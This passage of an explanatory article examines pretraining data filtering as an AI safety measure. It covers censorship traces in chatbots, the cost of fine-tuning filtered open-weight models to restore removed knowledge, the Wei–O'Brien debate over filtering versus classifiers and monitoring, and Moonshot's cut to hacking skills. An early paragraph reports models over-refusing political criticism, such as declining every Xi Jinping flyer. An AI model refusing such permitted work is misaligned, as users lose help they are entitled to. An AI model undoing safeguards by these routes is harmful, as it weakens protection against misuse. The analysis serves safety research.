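The evidence from commercial models is indirect. People who write in Chinese may think better of their government than people who write about it in English, regardless of state media's influence. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies has other possible explanations, but argue that only the influence of state media explains all the results.

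Some American models also seem to apply foreign speech laws to users who aren't subject to them. Osmonbekov (2026), in Fortune's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board, which asked ten models, including a Chinese one, to write political criticism. On average they refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. When Gemini 3 Pro refused, its reasoning often cited laws against insulting a monarch, so it had learned about the restrictions. The refusals are little evidence of whether the models have learned what the critics think.

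### The same question in two scripts

Waight and colleagues mainly measured what the state adds to the record. Removals are harder to detect because there is no text to search for. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, looked for signs of removal in seven American models by asking the same questions in Simplified and Traditional characters. The wording is the same in both scripts, so translation can't explain a difference in the answers. The questions covered 1,147 subjects sensitive in China and, as a control, 491 ordinary nouns.

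When asked in Simplified Chinese to describe the Uyghurs, ChatGPT wrote about farming, music and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. When asked in Traditional Chinese, it described surveillance, camps and pressure on Uyghurs to give up their religion.

The overall results are more mixed than this example. Ahmed and colleagues compared how opinionated the answers were, how a classifier rated them, and which adjectives the models associated with each subject. On these measures, answers to questions in Simplified characters looked significantly more censored for four, four and three of the seven models, or 11 results out of 21, where chance alone would produce about one. The classifier was trained to tell Baidu's censored encyclopedia from Chinese Wikipedia, so it may partly respond to mainland style. The models refused more often in Traditional characters overall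 (9,835 times against 7,850), which is the opposite of what one would expect from censored source text, although the researchers also count differences in refusals as evidence.

ChatGPT's weights clearly held information about the Uyghur camps, since the model produced it in Traditional Chinese characters. The model left this information out when asked in Simplified characters, although nobody is known to have trained it to do so. It had learned one account of the Uyghurs from mainland text and another from text written elsewhere, and it didn't use the second to fill the gaps in the first. A user can get the missing account by asking in another language, but must first suspect that something is missing.

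The model behind DeepSeek's withdrawn answers had already learned the forbidden material and connected it with the question, so the material would come back if the company switched off the filter. Switching off a filter can't restore a view that the sources in a language omit, and training on more of the same sources is likely to strengthen the official account, as it did in Llama 2.

None of these chatbots learned only from censored text. Ahmed and colleagues describe the closest experiment, in which Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur together. Embeddings trained on Baidu's encyclopedia and embeddings trained on Chinese Wikipedia associated very different adjectives with subjects that the Communist Party censors. Word embeddings can't reason, so a capable chatbot trained on the same text might recover more of what was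 censored. It might detect that the official histories cover the spring of 1989 only briefly, but it could hardly work out from them who died in Beijing that June.

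## What this means for filtering as a safety measure

Political censorship works if most people never see the suppressed account. Keeping knowledge of weapons from people who want it is harder, because a few of them will work hard to get it. The value of filtering as a safety measure therefore depends less on whether content can return than on who can bring it back and what data, skill and money they need.

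### Hosted models and downloaded ones

Someone who uses a model through a company's website or API can only change the prompt. They can try a jailbreak, paste in documents or have the model search the web, but run-time filters check the traffic and the company can close the account. If the company sells fine-tuning, customers can change the weights too, though only with training data that the company can inspect. Filtering the pretraining data does little to stop a user who pastes in a research paper. It would help more against someone who stole the weights, because they would contain less of the filtered information.

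Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids all of these checks and can fine-tune it as often as they like without the developer noticing. The difficulty of restoring the missing knowledge protects the model only until one person does it and publishes the result, because others can then download that version without knowing how to restore the knowledge themselves.

The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025. So if a closed model needs a safeguard today, an open-weight model may need one within a year, and that safeguard would have to work without run-time filters.

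### The price of fine-tuning

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. Each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. The table applies this to training runs described earlier, with times for one chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second.

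| Training run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model with a document filter on medical papers | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | $6.2 \times 10^{14}$ | 1.5 seconds |
| The same, for a model with suppression during pretraining | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ | 32 seconds |
| Fine-tuning a filtered model on biology papers | 6.9 billion | 300 million | $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ | about 9 hours |
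| Pretraining that model | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 1.8 years |

The nine hours and the 32 seconds measure different things. O'Brien and colleagues stopped after 300 million tokens, when their filtered model was still well behind the unfiltered one on questions about the target domain, so nine hours is the length of an attack that did not close the gap. The 32 seconds is how long Glarou and Jaggi needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting the text of medical papers, which is little evidence of how well a model answers questions. When they extended that attack to 0.08% of pretraining, or about four minutes by the same estimate, the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the model with only a filter.

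The formula also underestimates the chip time needed. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning took 17 hours on two processors, about four times the estimated chip time. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that is still only about $70. Glarou and Jaggi likewise call their own figures small in absolute terms.

Larger models take more computation to attack. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). It uses only some of them for each token, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists the number used as undisclosed. If the model used 50 billion per token, fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens would take about $9 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or two and a half days on the same chip.

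However, the model is too large for any single chip. At one byte per weight, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An attacker would have to rent a cluster and know how to run it, which rules out most hobbyists but not a well-funded group.

### Whether data and expertise are the real obstacles

If computation is this cheap, the remaining obstacles are suitable data and people who know how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment fits this view. By the estimate above, pretraining their model would cost about $32,000 at $2 an hour, less than a sixth of the cost of having experts write the WMDP questions.

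For biology, the scarcity of data may offer real protection, but only for material that is harder to find than the public papers used in the fine-tuning experiment. Anyone who has the right papers can put them in the prompt. In that case, the public is protected because few people have the documents, and the filter helps by keeping the model from being another source of them.

Another model could also supply the data. Anthropic reported a covert campaign to copy the capabilities of one of its models into another without permission, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). The account doesn't connect this campaign with weapons, and Anthropic's run-time filters should block many hazardous answers. Still, distillation on this scale means a filtered model's owner can train it on another model's output as well as on text written by people.

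Data is much less of an obstacle in cybersecurity. Code and descriptions of known flaws are plentiful, and a computer can check automatically whether an attack on a test system worked. A model can therefore improve by trial and error, using reinforcement learning, even without a collection of suitable documents, though this takes more skill and computation than fine-tuning on papers.

Expertise is also becoming easier to get. O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model with a search tool adds little for an attacker who could use the tool directly. In a 2026 post in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien describes this argument as a failure to look beyond the chatbots of the time. O'Brien can program but still gets "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that run experiments around the clock.

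If agents can do that for a researcher, they can presumably do much of the fine-tuning for someone less skilled, unless their own safeguards stop them. They can't grow a virus, and a novice may not notice when a protocol is wrong. But the UK AI Security Institute found that novices wrote feasible protocols far more often with a model's help, which suggests that some of this expertise is also becoming easier to get. Data and expertise are still scarcer than computation in biology, but a developer should not count on expertise staying scarce.

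### The dispute between Wei and O'Brien

In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on the social network X why the company had decided that filtering was not the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged that filtering is appealing because people can't get much out of a model that contains little information about a dangerous subject, even if they jailbreak it or steal its weights.

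But when Anthropic removed only text directly about such weapons, the model's abilities in those areas fell relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought a filter strong enough to make the model truly unhelpful would probably have to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry. Wei was not sure the lower risk would justify the loss to science, and expected filtering to become less useful as models rely more on tools and less on memory. Anthropic preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, which it can update when people find new jailbreaks.

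Kyle O'Brien, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but wanted to see the evidence. Wei had given no figures. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or several stages of filtering, and whether it had tested the models with exam questions or with realistic tasks designed by experts. He also asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

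O'Brien also asked what had replaced the removed documents. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, replacing them with general biology material prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic deleted the documents without replacing them, it may have overestimated how much useful scientific knowledge a model loses through filtering.

In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, filtering lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points, which fits Wei's description of small effects. The researchers read samples of the flagged documents and found that they did contain the harmful material. This check reveals false alarms but not missed documents, so it doesn't show whether a better filter would have lowered accuracy further.

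The two sides also wanted different things from a filter. Anthropic needed assurance that a model with tools couldn't give serious help with a weapon. O'Brien's team showed that a much smaller model knew little about the target domain when given only the question. A filter can limit what a model knows without preventing it from giving serious help once it has tools, and nobody has published an experiment that measures both effects in a large model. O'Brien hoped to study how filtering changes with scale but lacked the computing power.

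A participant in the discussion took Wei's point about tools further. Even if a filter removed the dangerous knowledge perfectly and damaged nothing else, an agent could still look the knowledge up, so the developer would need a way to stop it, such as monitoring. If the monitoring were good enough, the developer would not need the filter.

This argument works only if monitoring almost never fails. Suppose it misses one harmful request in 100, and half of those missed requests depend on knowledge that neither the model nor the user has and that the model can't look up. A filter would then halve the number of harmful requests that succeed. The argument also doesn't apply to open-weight models, which the developer can't monitor at all. O'Brien defended filtering mainly on this ground, and accepted that for a closed model the loss to science was open to reasonable debate.

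### A separate model for vetted scientists

O'Brien also proposed a way to reduce that loss. The developer would pretrain a model on filtered data and then split it into two versions. More than 99% of users would get the general version, which might cover biology up to about first-year doctoral level. The developer would continue pretraining the other version on the text the filter had removed and offer it only to registered users, such as biologists.

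Training the second version need not take much extra computation. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used removed about 8% of documents from the main phase of pretraining. If those documents are of average length, training on them once would add roughly 8% to the computation. The developer would also have to repeat the chatbot training for each version.

Someone would still have to decide who qualifies, and a student or an independent researcher might find it hard to register. The second version would also be an attractive target for theft. Publishing the second version's weights would make the separation pointless, so under the proposal, a company could release the general version openly while keeping the second on its own servers.

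The general version could still read a paper or search for one, so the proposal doesn't answer Wei's objection about tools. It answers part of the objection about useful science, because scientists who need the removed knowledge would have a model trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues' earlier idea of connecting a filtered model to a restricted database has a similar purpose but leaves the knowledge out of the weights altogether.

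Run-time filters also hinder science. WDBO reports that Anthropic's older safeguards were mostly meant to keep novices from recreating known bioweapons, while those on newer models such as Claude Fable 5 restrict a wide range of biological questions with both peaceful and harmful uses. In one case, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The company acknowledged that such research could lead to vaccines and treatments as well as a more dangerous virus.

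Anthropic has therefore accepted at run time some of the loss that Wei gave as a reason against broad filtering. But a company can relax a run-time filter for a trusted laboratory in an afternoon, while it has to retrain a model trained on filtered data to restore what is missing.

### What developers do in practice

Anthropic did filter some of the training data for Claude Opus 4, according to another participant in the discussion of Wei's post. The company wanted to keep the model below the level of risk at which it requires stronger safeguards, but the tests did not show that the model was below it. Anthropic therefore released the model with those safeguards, including its classifiers.

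OpenAI used filtering for gpt-oss, an open-weight model for which it couldn't rely on classifiers. It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that OpenAI had hinted at similar filtering in GPT-4o, but that companies reveal very little about their pretraining.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI also tried to make the model as dangerous as possible by fine-tuning it on harmful biology tasks with access to a web browser, and separately on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI reported that the results still fell short of o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. This test is closer to a real attack than counting tokens is, because the biology part combined fine-tuning with search. But it can't show how much the filter contributed without an unfiltered version of gpt-oss for comparison.

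Moonshot AI published such a comparison in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier writes that the company had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training progressed, and had traced this to security material in a late stage of general training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then gave the model a short hint and the source code of programs with recently disclosed flaws, and counted how often the model could take control of the program within three attempts.

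A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version meant for release solved 81%. The older K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removal therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement:

$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} \approx 17\%$$

This is only a partial test of pretraining filters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with additional training, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. General programming tasks also teach a model to read code and find mistakes in it, and an attacker needs much the same skills. Removing security material without weakening a model's programming skills may be harder than removing one branch of biology without weakening its knowledge of the others.

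The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that Moonshot doesn't want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", though the company doesn't claim that the model is harmless. A modest reduction can matter if the aim is to avoid extending that frontier. In Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro solved more tasks than DeepSeek's existing open model V4.1-Flash (85.7%) before the removal and fewer after it. Anyone looking for the most capable open model for hacking would have less reason to choose Moonshot's, but would be no worse off than before.

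Nobody outside Moonshot had verified these figures when the company announced the model. NIST, the US standards agency, published a score of 32% for the older K3 on ExploitBench, another test of exploit development. That score put K3 ahead of the previous leader among open-weight models. The two tests differ, so the similar percentages don't confirm each other.

By the time of Moonshot's announcement, O'Brien had become more pessimistic about filtering alone, and worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution and that *Deep Ignorance* had made it look too promising. O'Brien thought aggressive filtering might work for a while, but that developers also needed models that resist learning the removed material and resist reasoning about it when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien considers building such models an unsolved scientific problem that developers should invest in immediately.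 A reader who had seen little sign of filtering among open-weight developers asked which companies relied on it.

Moonshot planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November. Outside researchers could then fine-tune the model on security tasks and measure how quickly it improves. To tell how much of that improvement comes from undoing the removal, they would also need to fine-tune the version trained without the removal. Moonshot has not said it will release that version.
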